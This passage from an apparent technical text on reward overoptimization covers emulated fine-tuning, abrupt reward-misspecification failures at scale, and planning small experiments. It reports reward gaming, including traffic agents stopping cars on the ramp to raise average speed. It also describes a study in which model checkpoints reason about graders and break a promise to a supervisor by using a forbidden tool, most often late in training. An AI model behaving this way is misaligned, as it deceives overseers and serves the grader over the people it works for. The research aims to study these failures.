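### Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large model

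In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tune only a small model and add the resulting change in its log-probabilities to those of a large model that has not been fine-tuned. They call this emulated fine-tuning.

The method follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Take any fine-tuned model π_ft and, as in DPO, use its log-ratio as the reward:

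r(y) = β ln [π_ft(y) / π_ref(y)].

With this reward, exp(r/β) equals π_ft/π_ref, so Z is 1 and the formula returns π_ft. Every fine-tuned model is therefore the optimal policy for some reward, even if its developers never used reinforcement learning. Mitchell and colleagues take this reward from the small model and put the large model in the place of the reference policy:

π(y) ∝ π_large(y) · π_small,ft(y) / π_small(y).

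The coefficient β cancels. In log form, the formula takes the large model's log-probability, adds the small model's log-probability after fine-tuning, and subtracts the small model's log-probability before fine-tuning. Normalising the probabilities would again require a sum over all possible responses, so the program applies the formula one token at a time and rescales over the vocabulary at each step. This only approximates the formula for whole responses.

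One of the paper's examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented probabilities, the calculation for the next word looks like this:

| Next word | Small, before | Small, after | Ratio | Large, before | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Paris | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Beijing | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

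Fine-tuning taught the small model to answer with a place, but not which place is correct. The large model gives Paris a higher probability than Beijing but tends to continue with a year. Combining the two models gives the right answer.

Mitchell and colleagues tested combining a base model of one size with the fine-tuning of another. They used three model families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Combining a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models, but improved helpfulness less. Combining a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Knowledge therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, while fine-tuning at a larger scale does more for helpfulness.

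The ratios can be unreliable for rare words, which small models predict badly. Ignoring the large model's adjustment for the least likely words reduced factual errors slightly at one setting, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but raised them to about 0.35 at two stricter settings.

The method could also carry over the small model's reward errors. If the small policy has reached its optimum against a flawed proxy, its ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, where r includes the proxy's errors. In the three-response example at β = 1, training raises the overrated third response from 1% to 12%. Suppose a larger reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The third response starts lower, but the combination still raises it about twelvefold, from 0.1% to 1.2%.

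Mitchell and colleagues did not measure overoptimization, since they had no gold reward to compare with a proxy. Only their Llama 2 chat models were trained with RLHF, while the other two families learned from example conversations. Emulated fine-tuning can therefore preview, with little compute, how a large model would behave with a small model's training, but it is poorly suited to finding out what the large model would learn if it were trained directly with the same reward model.

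### Abrupt changes with capability

A trend across several small models can also fail to continue in larger ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, using nine flawed rewards in all. They varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

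In one case, the agent controls self-driving cars merging onto a highway. The true goal includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks merge their cars, which slightly slows the traffic behind them. Networks above a certain size stop their cars on the ramp instead. The many cars on the highway keep their speed, so the average goes up, but the passengers on the ramp stay stuck. A line fitted to the smaller networks' results would not have predicted this change.

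The other four flawed rewards caused no such loss, and in one Atari task the larger agents did better by both measures. These networks were tiny compared with language models and learned from hand-written rewards, so RLHF may not have similar thresholds. Still, the results show that a smooth trend at small sizes may not continue at larger ones, even when proxy and true reward are strongly correlated, as they were in most of these tasks.

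Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much the policies' actions differed from those of a trusted small-to-medium network. Each of the three detectors they compared performed close to chance on at least one of five tasks. KL divergence from a reference policy has the same weakness, because it measures how much a policy has changed, not whether it has become worse.

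Gao and colleagues thought their laws might fail for a different reason, once policies can deliberately manipulate the proxy. A policy would first need some idea of what its grader rewards, and small models show little sign of this. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* examined 228 pairs of responses with similar gold scores but very different proxy scores, and found no text addressed to the grader.

Larger models sometimes reason about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. On tests designed to bring out this reasoning, the checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

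To test whether beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

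| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The researchers repeated the experiment at four checkpoints in the training run, using harmless preferences such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader grew over training. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to beliefs about what others want in general.

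This evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the grader in the documents scores code and is not a learned preference model. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably. Following a grader's preferences falls short of manipulating the grader. But the behaviour grew during training at a far larger scale than the small experiments, which somewhat supports Gao and colleagues' caution about extrapolating from models that show no sign of it.

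### What a small run can decide

The size of the proxy reward model shifts the peak in gold reward, and policy size seems to shift it little, so the best way to save compute is probably to shrink only the policy. Training a small policy against the reward model intended for the large run tests that reward model's actual errors. If the reward model is shrunk too, the experiment tests one that nobody plans to use. Scoring a response also takes much less compute than training the policy that wrote it.

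| Decision | What a small run can support | What needs a check at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and training code | Whether the penalty has the right gradient | Rounding errors and delays in large-scale sampling |
| Reward model | Whether gold reward rises, and which habits the proxy overrates | Whether a more capable policy finds other errors |
| β and stopping point | A range of values to try | The values themselves |
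| Remedy | Which candidates fail even in favourable conditions | The choice among the rest |

The first row is the safest to apply to larger models, because a term whose gradient is zero on average has that average at any model size. For the second row, if a small policy exploits an error in the reward model, a larger one probably can too, but a small policy's failure to find an error is little evidence that a larger one will also miss it.

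One full-size run with frequent evaluations and saved checkpoints can show whether the decline comes earlier than expected, without repeating the whole sweep. The evaluations need a measure other than the training reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker scorer, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end, long after the stronger models' scores had levelled off.

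Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is how much less likely the same policy is to write those answers without the rubric. The signal shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In four runs with 7-billion-parameter policies, it correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger models' scores, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. It works only for tasks with a written rubric, and it can't detect faults in the rubric.
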